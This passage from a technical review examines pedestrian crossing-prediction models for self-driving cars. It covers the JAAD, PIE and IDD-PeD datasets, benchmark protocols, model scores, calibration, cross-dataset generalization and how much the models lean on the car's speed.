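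Most participants are also young adults. The pedestrians in Leeds were 19 to 34 years old, and those in the shuttle experiment had an average age of 27. However, *A least action principle for interceptive walking* includes 16 Korean children with an average age of 12, who walked on a treadmill with a handrail. *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing* found that older people behaved more safely in virtual reality than in a field test. Autonomous vehicles also need to be ready for very young children, such as a four-year-old running after a ball, but this behavior is much harder to study in a headset.

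Virtual experiments also raise the base rate of crossing, because the researcher tells everyone to cross. If people had taken only 5% of the gaps instead of 30%, the precision of Jayaraman and colleagues' model would have fallen from 75% to about 27% at the same error rates.

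## Benchmark tests on video from moving cars

Video from a moving car includes many people who do not want to cross, unlike the virtual-reality experiments. Researchers usually train and test crossing predictors on two collections of such video from York University in Toronto, Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) and Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE).

### JAAD and PIE

JAAD, which is older than PIE, consists of short clips. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017) reports that they were cut from about 240 hours of driving. The clips total 82,000 frames, or about 46 minutes, so JAAD is a selection of eventful moments, not a sample of ordinary driving. PIE consists of long, continuous recordings from one city.

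| | JAAD | PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Filmed in | Five places in North America and Europe, with some rain, snow and night | Downtown Toronto, by day, sunny or overcast |
| Footage | 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds | More than six hours |
| Pedestrians | About 2,800, of whom 686 have behaviour labels | 1,842, all with behaviour labels |
| Average time in view | 4.7 seconds | 13.4 seconds |
| Crossed in front of the car | 353 of 1,872 (19%) | 499 of 1,781 (28%) |
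| Speed of the car | Categories such as "moving slow" | Measured by the car's own sensors |

Most of these details come from *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos) and *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues), the papers that introduced the datasets. The crossing counts come from Rasouli and Kotseruba, who left out people with very short tracks. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists JAAD's filming locations as North York, New York, Hamburg, Lviv and Kremenchuk.

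In both datasets, annotators drew a box around each pedestrian in every frame and marked how much of the person was hidden. They also recorded whether people near the road were walking or standing, and whether they were looking at traffic. JAAD labels looks of more than a second separately from brief glances, and also labels nods and hand gestures. PIE adds boxes for traffic lights, signs, crosswalks and nearby vehicles.

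PIE's labels also record whether each person was at an intersection or mid-block, and whether there was a signal or crosswalk. Kalatian and Farooq used these labels to find their 47 unsignalized mid-block crossings, which are 9% of the 517 crossings in the dataset. The usual test set contains 719 of PIE's 1,842 pedestrians, according to *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021). If the mid-block crossings are spread evenly, only about 18 are in the test set, so a model could get all of them wrong and still have a good overall score.

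The labels described in the original JAAD paper don't allow a similar count, because they cover lanes, crosswalks, signs and signals but not whether a place is mid-block. Most of the locations have no stop sign or traffic light. However, *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) describes the recordings as focused on intersections, so many of the crossings are probably at unsignalized corners.

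### Labels of perceived intention

Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues labeled intention in PIE by showing video clips to more than 700 people and asking, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" Each clip lasted about three seconds. If the car was moving, the clip ended 1.5 to 3 seconds before the person crossed or the car passed. Fifteen viewers rated each pedestrian on a five-point scale, and they largely agreed.

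The viewers saw an intention to cross in all but two of the 514 people who crossed in front of the car. They also saw it in 898 people who did not cross in front of the car. As a crossing forecast, their judgments would have a recall above 99% but a precision of 36%. Perceived intention could therefore help a car rule out the 430 people who showed no wish to cross, but it is little help in predicting which of the others will cross. The viewers also saw about six times as much video as a model does in the standard test.

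In PSI, a dataset that Chen, Jing and colleagues released in 2021, annotators marked how a pedestrian's apparent intention changed during a video and explained their judgments in words. PIE has only one averaged rating per person. A label that changes over time is more useful to an approaching car, since a person may give up waiting or decide to go. Like PIE's ratings, though, PSI's labels record only viewers' impressions.

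### The shared protocol

Early papers used different clips and scoring rules, so their results were hard to compare. Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2021), in *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, proposed a common test, which most later papers follow:

1. The model receives 16 consecutive frames, or 0.53 seconds of video, with a box around one pedestrian.
2. The clip ends 30 to 60 frames before an event, which is one to two seconds. For people who cross, the event is the moment they start. For everyone else, it is the last frame in which they are visible.
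3. The model gives a probability that the person will cross.
4. Researchers score the model on people who were not in the training data. In PIE, the test videos come from a different route through the city.

The protocol makes the forecast easier than it would be on the street, where a car has no information that an event is one or two seconds away. The test includes no clips from five seconds before a crossing, so it doesn't penalize a model for predicting a crossing far too early. When people don't cross, they often leave the picture because the car drives past them. Their clips tend to show someone near the edge of the image while the car is moving, which may help a model recognize them without learning anything about pedestrians.

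*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion* uses clips that overlap by 80%, so a new clip starts about every three frames and one person can supply around ten clips. The usual PIE training set has 4,770 clips of 880 people.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

The early benchmark models were recurrent networks, as is Kalatian and Farooq's LSTM. *Pedestrian Action Anticipation using Contextual Feature Fusion in Stacked RNNs* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2019) presents SF-GRU, a stack of recurrent networks built from gated recurrent units, which are simpler than LSTM units. The lowest layer processes the images, which are the most complex input, and higher layers add simpler inputs such as body pose, bounding box coordinates and the car's speed.

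PCPA, which Kotseruba and colleagues introduced together with the benchmark, gives pose, location and speed a recurrent network each and processes the images separately. It then uses attention to decide how much each frame and each kind of input should count. Attention gives frame t a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of frame t = exp(s of frame t) / sum of exp(s) over all frames

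If three frames have scores of 0, 0 and 2, their weights are 11%, 11% and 79%. The last frame, which might show the person turning towards the road, dominates the forecast.

Graph networks represent a scene or a body as points joined by lines. In Pedestrian Graph+ (2022), the points are body joints. Each layer updates a joint using the joints connected to it, so information about a moving ankle reaches the knee and then the hip. Other graph models connect the pedestrian to traffic lights and other road users.

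Transformers use attention throughout, comparing every element of the input directly with every other. PIT (2023) does this within each frame to model how the pedestrian, the vehicle and the surroundings affect one another. PedFormer (2023) relies mainly on movement and predicts both the pedestrian's trajectory and whether they will cross. Some transformers need few inputs. According to *ESIA* (2026), PedCMT uses only bounding boxes and the car's speed. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, which uses only bounding boxes, to imitate a larger model with more inputs.

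### How TrajFusionNet+ works

*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) combines a transformer for movement, a vision network and a graph. The model uses the pedestrian's bounding boxes, the car's speed and camera images. It doesn't estimate body pose or head orientation separately, though both may be visible in the images.

1. **Predict the boxes and speed.** A transformer takes the recent boxes and car speeds and forecasts both for the next 60 frames, or two seconds. It produces all 60 steps at once, which is faster than producing them one by one.
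2. **Draw the boxes on the images.** The model takes four frames, spaced five frames apart, and draws the observed and predicted boxes on them. It draws in only two of the three colour channels, so the person's appearance remains visible in the third. A vision network processes each picture, and another transformer looks for changes across the four.
3. **Build a graph.** Software divides the same four frames into regions such as road, sidewalk, people and vehicles. The graph links the pedestrian to seven other points: the two largest other people, the two largest vehicles, the centre of the road area, and the nearest points of the road and the sidewalk.
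4. **Process the movement and the graph together.** A further transformer receives the observed boxes and speeds, the predicted ones and an encoding of the graph.
5. **Combine the results.** A few final layers merge the output of step 4 with the output of the vision network and produce the crossing probability. Researchers call this late fusion, because the two branches stay separate until the end.

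Each link in the graph has an angle and a distance, which is measured in the image rather than in metres. Suppose the woman across from the pharmacy is at (0.70, 0.55), given as shares of the image's width and height, and the nearest point of the road is at (0.67, 0.59). The distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and the link points down and to the left from her.

The graph has no point for a crosswalk or a traffic light, although both can appear in the images given to the vision network. When Landry and Akhloufi removed the graph, the F1 score fell by only 0.01 on each dataset. Removing the predicted movement from step 4 lowered F1 on PIE from 0.87 to 0.84. Leaving the boxes off the images made no difference on PIE but lowered F1 on JAAD from 0.73 to 0.64. Removing the car's speed reduced performance on PIE the most.

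### Scores on PIE and JAAD

The table shows scores that Landry and Akhloufi collected for models trained and tested on the same dataset. The JAAD scores are for the full set.

| Model | PIE precision | PIE recall | PIE F1 | JAAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF-GRU | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| PCPA | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Pedestrian Graph+ | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
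| PIT | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| PedFormer | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| TrajFusionNet | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| TrajFusionNet+ | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

TrajFusionNet+ has an F1 of 0.87 on PIE, compared with 0.78 for PCPA, entirely because it raises fewer false alarms. For every 100 clips that led to a crossing, PCPA identified 89 and raised about 40 false alarms, while TrajFusionNet+ identified 88 and raised about 14. Fewer false alarms would make the ride much smoother, but TrajFusionNet+ misses about as many crossings as PCPA.

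Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the best models mean little, because an accuracy of 92% measured on 719 people has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Results also vary from one version of a model to the next. *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) reports a recall of 0.82 on JAAD for the original model, while the 2026 comparison reports 0.78.

Scores are lower on JAAD than on PIE partly because crossings are rarer there. About 18% of the clips in the full JAAD test lead to a crossing, compared with 27% in PIE, as calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. If JAAD had PIE's share of crossings and TrajFusionNet+ kept the same error rates, its F1 on JAAD would be about 0.79. The remaining gap to its F1 of 0.87 on PIE must have other causes, such as JAAD's more varied weather, shorter tracks and lack of exact car speeds.

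F1 can be misleading when most people in a dataset cross. In a smaller version of JAAD, limited to people with behaviour labels, about 63% of clips lead to a crossing, so always predicting "crossing" would give an F1 of 0.77. PCPA has an F1 of 0.73 on this version. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random crosser above a random non-crosser, is 0.47, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

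Scores also differ widely between situations, which an average doesn't show. Rasouli and Kotseruba grouped the PIE test clips by situation and evaluated forecasts made one to three seconds ahead. They measured average precision, which summarizes precision across all possible thresholds. Random guessing gives an average precision about equal to the share of clips that lead to a crossing.

| Situation | Share that led to a crossing | PedFormer's average precision |
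|---|---|---|
| Car standing still | 79% | 0.95 |
| Car faster than 30 km/h | 4% | 0.16 |
| Red light for the car | 68% | 0.97 |
| No traffic light | 10% | 0.66 |
| Pedestrian walking | 51% | 0.93 |
| Pedestrian standing | 18% | 0.82 |

Rasouli and Kotseruba attribute the fall at higher speeds to the car's motion and to less predictable pedestrians. Part of the fall comes from the lower share of crossings at those speeds, and at over 30 km/h the model still does about four times better than guessing. But a model with an average precision of 0.16 would be of little use to a planner, because most of its warnings would be false. That figure is based on only 25 crossing clips. Mid-block streets usually have faster cars and no traffic light, so the overall PIE scores probably overstate how well the models would do there.

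Forecasts for the same person can also fluctuate as the car approaches. When Rasouli and Kotseruba averaged PedFormer's forecasts for each person, its accuracy was 91%. When they required the forecast to be right in every clip of a person, its accuracy fell to 80%, and PCPA's fell from 88% to 72%. A car that acted on each new forecast might repeatedly brake and release.

Landry and Akhloufi's 2025 paper gives examples of the errors behind such scores. In a PIE video, the car stopped to let people use a zebra crossing, and a pedestrian standing almost still beside the crossing then jaywalked, though the model had predicted they would stay. In a JAAD video, the model failed to predict that someone coming out of a shop in poor light would turn straight into the road. In another, the car was turning, so a person walking along the roadside moved sideways through the picture as if crossing, and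 the model wrongly predicted that they would cross.

### Processing times

TrajFusionNet+ takes 197 milliseconds per forecast on a consumer graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 3060, including the time to prepare its inputs. A car at 30 mph travels 2.6 metres in that time. The model's predecessor takes 12 milliseconds, or 16 centimetres, because it doesn't need a graph. With a faster program for dividing the images into regions, the new model takes 88 milliseconds and its F1 on PIE falls by 0.01. For most uses, the predecessor's speed probably matters more than the full model's extra 0.01 in F1.

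Dividing four images into regions takes most of the 197 milliseconds, at 41 milliseconds per image. A car that updated its forecast every five frames could reuse three of the divided images from earlier forecasts, leaving about 74 milliseconds of work after the newest frame arrives. But the vision network has to process a separate set of pictures for each pedestrian, because each has a different box. Forecasts would therefore take longer on crowded streets unless the computer could process all the pedestrians at once.

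A model's published running time can vary several-fold depending on which steps are counted. Landry and Akhloufi reported a total time for PCPA of 48 milliseconds in 2025 and 239 milliseconds in 2026, on the same graphics card. The figures are consistent with counting one pose estimate in the earlier paper and 16, one per frame, in the later one.

None of these times include detecting and tracking the pedestrian, planning, or braking. Landry and Akhloufi exclude detection and tracking because every model needs them, which is reasonable for comparing models but not for estimating a car's total delay.

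### Head orientation and pose in video

Software can often tell from an image whether someone is looking at the traffic. In the original JAAD experiments, a network had an average precision of 80% when it was given only the top third of the box around a person, compared with 75% when it was given the whole body. Sunglasses and clothing that covered part of the face caused many of the errors. For recognizing walking, the lower half of the box likewise worked slightly better than the whole.

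Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos tried to predict whether 315 people approaching or standing at the kerb would cross. Predictions based only on whether people were looking and walking were 39% accurate, and adding the street's width, signs and crosswalks raised this to 63%. Always predicting a crossing would have been 74% accurate, because 234 of the 315 people crossed. Information about the surroundings therefore improved the predictions, but neither version was a useful predictor.

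In the PIE paper, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues compared inputs for estimating perceived intention. A model given images of the pedestrian and their immediate surroundings was 71% accurate, and adding bounding boxes raised this to 79%. Movement helped most with pedestrians who were distant or partly hidden, while pose and surroundings mattered more for those in clear view. But viewers judged that about 77% of all PIE pedestrians wanted to cross. If the test clips had the same mix, always answering "yes" would have been nearly as accurate as the best model.

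A camera captures less detail of a person's head the farther away they are. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier, an adult 30 metres away is 57 pixels tall, and the head is only seven or eight of those. PIE's wide-angle lens makes people smaller still. In JAAD, the people with behaviour labels were on average only 6 to 20 metres from the car. A car at 30 mph needs 20 metres to stop when braking hard, so results for these people are weak evidence of whether the head is readable when a forecast would be most useful.

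In Rasouli and Kotseruba's results, two models had higher average precision for the smallest, most distant pedestrians than for the largest. SF-GRU, which uses images and pose, scored 0.89 for people less than 80 pixels tall, 0.60 for those of 100 to 150 pixels and 0.64 for those over 300. PedFormer, which relies mostly on movement, scored 0.90, 0.86 and 0.74 for the same groups. Other differences between the groups, such as the speed of the car, probably explain much of this pattern. The results still suggest that models can predict crossings by small, distant figures without a clear view of the head.

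Vinkestijn and You come closest to isolating the effect of head orientation. Their vision-language model receives eight frames and a written list of seven cues to check, including "head and gaze". Adding only this cue to a prompt with no cues raised F1 at four seconds from 0.31 to 0.50. But removing it from the full list left F1 unchanged at 0.55, and F1 at one and three seconds was slightly higher without it. The other cues seem to make it redundant.

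This test changes the prompt but not the pictures, so the pedestrian's head is still visible when the prompt doesn't mention it. The model may not detect it well, because Vinkestijn and You shrank each frame to 336 by 336 pixels. At that size, an adult 30 metres away is about 18 pixels tall, with a head of two or three pixels. They also trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

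None of these studies directly tests how much seeing a pedestrian's head helps prediction. Such a test would blur or cover the head, leave everything else unchanged, and report the results by distance and occlusion. TrajFusionNet+ scores well without a separate estimate of pose, which suggests that pose estimates aren't essential on these datasets, where movement, signals and the car's behaviour already provide a lot of information.

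### Forecasts up to four seconds ahead

Few researchers test predictions at the longer horizons required for gentle braking. Of 40 papers that Vinkestijn and You reviewed, 14 covered horizons longer than two seconds and 7 reached four seconds. In those that report scores, the scores fall as the horizon lengthens. CIPF, a 2023 model, had an F1 score of 0.84 at one second and 0.61 at four.

Vinkestijn and You retrained several models on PIE for forecasts two to four seconds ahead and gave all of them the same half second of video. Their own system, GLANCE-LT, combines two probabilities: p from a model of movement called TrEP, and q from the vision-language model, which answers "yes" or "no" to whether the person will cross. The combined score is

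s = βp + (1 − β)q

where β sets how much the movement counts. For example, if p is 0.3, q is 0.7 and β is 0.6, the score is 0.46. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Model | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement only (TrEP) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Vision-language model only | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Even the four-second forecasts do better than always predicting a crossing, which would give an F1 of about 0.43. The combined model's accuracy at four seconds was 81%. Together with its F1, this implies a precision of about 64% and a recall of about 68%, so at its chosen threshold the model misses nearly one in three pedestrians who cross. Vinkestijn and You chose the threshold and β using half of the test data and scored the predictions on the other half, so a model with settings fixed in advance might do slightly worse.

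The vision-language model helps most when predicting three seconds ahead, when people's movements are still a weak guide to whether they will cross. Standing still is one of the few signs that already differ between crossers and others four seconds ahead, when 34% of future crossers were standing, compared with 64% of other people. At least in PIE, someone standing at the kerb is therefore less likely to cross than someone walking.

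PIP-Net, by Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), also forecasts up to four seconds ahead. Its dataset, Urban-PIP, was filmed with several cameras on the car, which can keep a pedestrian in view for longer than one forward-facing camera. But Vinkestijn and You note that PIP-Net uses its own test protocol, so its results aren't directly comparable with theirs.

*MTF-Net* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.90 on PIE, higher than TrajFusionNet+. The model combines bounding boxes, body pose, the area around the person and the wider scene. The boxes come from detection software, which is closer to what a car would have than hand-drawn boxes. Boxes and pose alone gave an F1 of 0.83. Adding the surrounding area raised it to 0.87, and adding the wider scene raised it to 0.90. Rahman and colleagues did not test the model without pose.

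The paper describes tests at one, two, three and four seconds but publishes only one set of scores, so the 0.90 can't show how well the model predicts four seconds ahead. It also uses 15 frames per second and its own split of the data, and doesn't say whether all clips of the same person are in the same part of the split. Its comparison gives PCPA an F1 of 0.75 on JAAD, while Landry and Akhloufi give 0.57 on the full set. The gap for this one model is larger than most improvements that papers in this field report.

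Longer forecasts will need new recordings. The PIE test set shrinks from 694 clips for one-second forecasts to 508 for four-second forecasts, and JAAD has only 59 clips for four-second forecasts, because most people aren't in view for long enough. Recordings from more mid-block streets would be especially useful because unsignalized crossings have no traffic light, which was the single cue, apart from the car's speed, that most improved the vision-language model's four-second forecasts.

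## Tests in new cities, traffic and conditions

In most benchmark papers, the training and test videos come from the same collection. A car in real traffic will also encounter streets, camera setups and people's habits that were not in its training data. Researchers can easily simulate this by training a predictor on one dataset and testing it on another.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

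In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) tested how well eleven models generalize across datasets. They used PIE, the full JAAD set and the smaller version of JAAD in which most people cross. Each model received 16 frames, as in the standard benchmark, but not the car's speed, because JAAD doesn't record it as a number.

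Every model in the study did worse when it was trained on the PIE dataset and tested on JAAD, or the reverse. Some did worse than random guesses that matched the share of people who cross. Transfer worked only from the full JAAD dataset to its smaller subset. The datasets differ in lighting, how large pedestrians appear and how often they are hidden, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

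Gesnouin and colleagues also averaged the forecasts of three copies of each model, one trained on each dataset. This test is easier because one of the copies had trained on videos from the same dataset as the test videos. Even so, PCPA had an F1 of 0.56 on PIE, compared with 0.78 in the standard test with speed. On the smaller version of JAAD, no model had an AUC above 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

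The ranking of the models also changed with the test set. On the full JAAD set, a general image network given only the last frame had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.38 for PCPA. On PIE, the same network had an F1 of 0.28. A model's benchmark rank is therefore a poor guide to its rank in another city.

Vinkestijn and You ran a similar test at longer horizons. They trained models on PIE and tested them on the smaller version of JAAD, estimating the car's speed from the video. The table gives the AUC of the movement model TrEP and of their vision-language model.

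| Model and test set | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP on PIE | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| TrEP on JAAD | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Vision-language model on PIE | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Vision-language model on JAAD | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

When predicting crossings three and four seconds ahead, the warning a car needs to brake gently, TrEP did no better than guessing on JAAD. The estimated speeds are probably not the cause, because TrEP did equally well with them on PIE. The vision-language model seems to transfer better, but JAAD has only 59 clips at four seconds, of which about 20 lead to a crossing. With so few clips, guessing could easily produce an AUC anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66.

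### Calibration on unfamiliar data

Gesnouin and colleagues also measured calibration. They grouped forecasts by the model's confidence in its answer, then compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of forecasts in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

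Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts. It is 90% confident in 80 of them and gets 85% of those right, and it is 60% confident in the other 20 and gets 40% of those right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

Models with nearly equal F1 scores can differ widely in calibration error. On the full JAAD set, PCPA and ResNet, a general image network, had F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.37 but calibration errors of 0.12 and 0.04.

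Gesnouin and colleagues then tried several ways to improve the calibration of I3D, a general video network. The table shows three of them, with errors averaged over the three test sets. The forecasts in the last column are again averages from three copies of the network, each trained on a different dataset.

| Method | Trained and tested on the same dataset | Copies from all three datasets |
|---|---|---|
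| No adjustment | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.042 | 0.085 |
| Variational last layer | 0.070 | 0.042 |

Temperature scaling was the best method on familiar data but worse than no adjustment on mixed data. Researchers choose its constant using clips from the training collection, so the right constant for Toronto may be wrong elsewhere. The variational method learns a range of plausible values for each weight in the network's last layer instead of one. It held up best, though its F1 on the full JAAD set fell from 0.57 to 0.43 when researchers combined the copies.

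Pre-training also improved I3D's calibration. Its calibration error on familiar data was 0.074 when it was first trained on a large collection of sports videos, compared with 0.166 when it started from random weights.

Even the smallest of these errors is large compared with the 2% braking threshold in the earlier example. A model that is off by four percentage points could predict a 1% chance of crossing for someone whose true chance is 5%. The average error doesn't show how often this happens, because it combines confident and unconfident forecasts.

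### Joint training on PIE and JAAD

Landry and Akhloufi trained models on PIE and JAAD together, without the car's speed as an input, and tested them on each dataset. The F1 score of their own model, TrajFusionNet+, fell from 0.87 to 0.77 on PIE. They also tested models trained without speed on one dataset at a time, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the drop came from removing speed and how much from combining the datasets.

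| Training | PIE F1 | PIE AUC | JAAD F1 | JAAD AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, with speed | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| One dataset, without speed | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Both datasets, without speed | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

On PIE, removing speed as an input accounts for 0.06 of the fall in F1, and joint training accounts for the other 0.04. On JAAD, where speed was recorded only as a category, removing it accounts for 0.02 and joint training for 0.06. These shares are approximate because Landry and Akhloufi did not train a joint model with speed, so the two changes may have interacted. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may also be chance.

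The model did worse on both datasets when it was trained on them jointly, even though it had more examples. Landry and Akhloufi suspect that models trained on one dataset fit its peculiarities. For instance, a bounding box of a given size corresponds to a different distance with a different camera, so a rule that works on one dataset can fail on the other.

Other models lost more. The original TrajFusionNet's score fell from 0.86 to 0.69 on PIE. A recurrent model by Yang and colleagues predicted a crossing for nearly every pedestrian in JAAD, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20. Landry and Akhloufi don't report scores for these models without speed on single datasets, so the models' losses can't be divided in the same way.

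Testing a model after joint training is still easier than testing it in a new city, because the model has already trained on footage from both collections used in the test.

### The car's speed as a clue

Removing only speed cut TrajFusionNet+'s recall on PIE from 0.88 to 0.76, while its precision hardly changed. The model missed 24 of every 100 clips that led to a crossing, up from 12.

The car's speed was also a strong predictor in other tests. In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) trained a model on PIE with the car's speed as its only input, and it had an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.74. In Vinkestijn and You's tests, a prompt that mentioned only the car's speed gave a higher F1 at every horizon than one listing all seven cues. The scores were 0.70 and 0.63 at two seconds, and 0.56 and 0.55 at four seconds.

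There are at least three possible reasons why the speed of a car helps to predict what a pedestrian will do.

One worrying problem is that a model given the car's speed can learn from the driver's reactions. A person drove the car in the PIE dataset, and drivers who see someone about to step out often slow down before the crossing starts. A model can then learn to treat slowing as a sign of a crossing, so its forecast partly reflects the driver's judgement, which is missing in a driverless car. If a driverless car holds its speed because the forecast is low, the constant speed will help keep the forecast low. If it slows for a speed bump, the forecast may rise for everyone at the kerb.

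The car's speed may help predict crossings because pedestrians respond to the car. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) describes evidence that people take a low speed as a sign of yielding, and cross more readily when a vehicle stops farther away. In the human data in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), people also start to cross earlier when the car brakes earlier. If that is the reason, speed is a valid input, and an automated car's braking would affect people in a similar way.

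Even then, the relationship between car speed and crossing depends on whether the car yields. In the same human data, when the car did not yield, people were generally more likely to cross in a gap of the same number of seconds if the car was faster. A model that has learned from yielding drivers that people cross more often in front of slow cars could therefore mispredict crossings when a car isn't yielding.

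Traffic lights are the third explanation for the link between car speed and crossing. A red light stops the car and lets people walk, so low speed and crossing occur together even if neither the driver nor the pedestrian reacts to the other. Mid-block, there is no red light to create this link. Azarmi and colleagues report that the car was standing still or moving slowly in most of PIE's crossings, but that fits all three explanations.

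Azarmi and colleagues tested how heavily five models rely on the car's speed by exchanging speed values between clips. F1 fell by 9.7% when they gave clips of people crossing in front of a slowing car the speeds of cars that held steady. The reverse exchange, for people who didn't cross, lowered it by 10.3%. They conclude that speed can bias a model towards the driver's behaviour. The test shows that the models use speed, but the result would be much the same if pedestrians were reacting to the car. The exchanged speeds also contradict the bounding boxes in the video, which still grow at the original rate, and that mismatch alone could cause errors.

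They then replaced speed with the rate at which the distance between the car and the pedestrian changes. The models scored about the same or slightly worse, and became somewhat less sensitive to swapped values. But when a pedestrian stands still ahead of the car, that rate nearly equals the car's speed, so most of any leak remains.

The most informative results come from crossings where the driver's behavior gave no clue. Among 17 people who crossed while the car was accelerating, the best of the five models recognized seven and the two worst recognized two each. Among eight who crossed mid-block, away from a zebra crossing, in front of a car at constant speed, the best models recognized three. These samples are tiny, and such crossings may be hard to predict for other reasons. But a driverless car would most need a forecast in these cases, and the failures are what a leak from the driver's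 behavior would produce.

A better test would vary the car's speed independently of the pedestrian, as virtual-reality experiments can, and check whether a model trained on street video still predicts who crosses.

### Indian traffic, occlusion and darkness

*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset filmed in dense city traffic where drivers rarely yield, even at crosswalks. IDD-PeD covers more than 5,000 pedestrians by day and night, mostly in places without a signal or crosswalk. The filming car's median speed was 30 km/h. People there often pause or change direction after starting to cross, which Bokkasam and colleagues call "rolling behavior".

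They trained eight existing models on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. The results therefore measure how hard the traffic is to predict even with local training data, not how well a model trained in Toronto would perform there. PCPA did best, with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.86 on PIE. The AUC of a newer version of PCPA that adds a map of the scene fell from 0.86 to 0.61. PCPA's F1 fell further, from 0.77 to 0.33, but F1 also depends on the proportion of pedestrians who cross, so AUC is the fairer comparison.

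The table gives the AUC of three models under different conditions.

| Condition | PCPA | SF-GRU | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear view | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pedestrian partly hidden | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Day | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Night | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Signalized scene | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Unsignalized scene | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Darkness hurt the models' predictions most. Two of the three models were close to guessing at night, when most US pedestrian deaths occur. Occlusion made little difference, which Bokkasam and colleagues attribute to the person still being visible in some frames. However, annotators drew the boxes around pedestrians by hand, so the models received a person's position even when a car's own software might have missed them. Both darkness and occlusion would probably hurt predictions more on a real car.

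PCPA and I3D did better in unsignalized scenes than in signalized ones, perhaps because most of the training examples were unsignalized. This is mildly encouraging for mid-block use, though unsignalized scenes also include corners.

Forecasts of people's paths were worse without signals. The typical error 1.5 seconds ahead rose from about 17 to 18 pixels for SGNet, the most accurate path model, and from about 38 to 49 for PIETraj, an older model. Interaction with the car made a larger difference, with SGNet's error at about 15 pixels for people who did not interact with the car and 24 for those who did. SGNet predicts 20 paths for each person, and its error is measured only on the closest one, which a car could not identify in advance.

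### Scoring large errors

Some forecasts can be badly wrong even when the average error is small. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) therefore counted forecasts that were off by more than one metre. It used drone recordings of one unsignalized intersection in Aachen, Germany, with one zebra crossing and three places where people cross informally. Each model used 1.6 seconds of movement to predict the next 2.4 seconds.

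They also changed the training penalty, which is usually the square of each error. Theirs multiplies that square by 1.2 whenever the error along either axis exceeds a metre, so an error of 0.9 metres gets a penalty of 0.81, and one of 1.1 metres gets 1.45 instead of 1.21.

| Model | Average error | Average error above 1 m | Final error | Final error above 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only, usual training | 0.210 m | 247 forecasts | 0.550 m | 7,521 forecasts |
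| Position only, new training | 0.190 m | 161 | 0.503 m | 6,033 |
| With vehicles and crossing zones, new training | 0.184 m | 107 | 0.491 m | 5,655 |

The new training reduced the average error by about 10%, but it cut the number of forecasts with an average error above a metre by 35%, so most of the benefit would not be visible in a comparison of averages.

The best model's average error at the end of the forecast was under half a metre, but in almost 10% of 59,095 forecasts it placed the person more than a metre from their true final position. The mean error in those cases was 1.5 metres, enough to place someone on the sidewalk who is actually in the lane, though some were probably harmless errors along the sidewalk.

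Avineri and colleagues caution that one metre is a practical choice and not a proven safety limit. They divided the pedestrians only into training and test groups, so they may have chosen the penalty using the test data. They also drew the crossing zones by hand for this one site. People can enter the road anywhere mid-block, so there may be no such zones to draw there. The results also don't show how often large errors would occur mid-block.

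Rasouli and Kotseruba give more weight to early forecasts of a crossing when they score models. A forecast made three seconds ahead counts about 12 times as much as one made a second ahead. Most models' scores on the PIE dataset barely changed, but precision fell by up to 6%.

### Needless braking where few people cross

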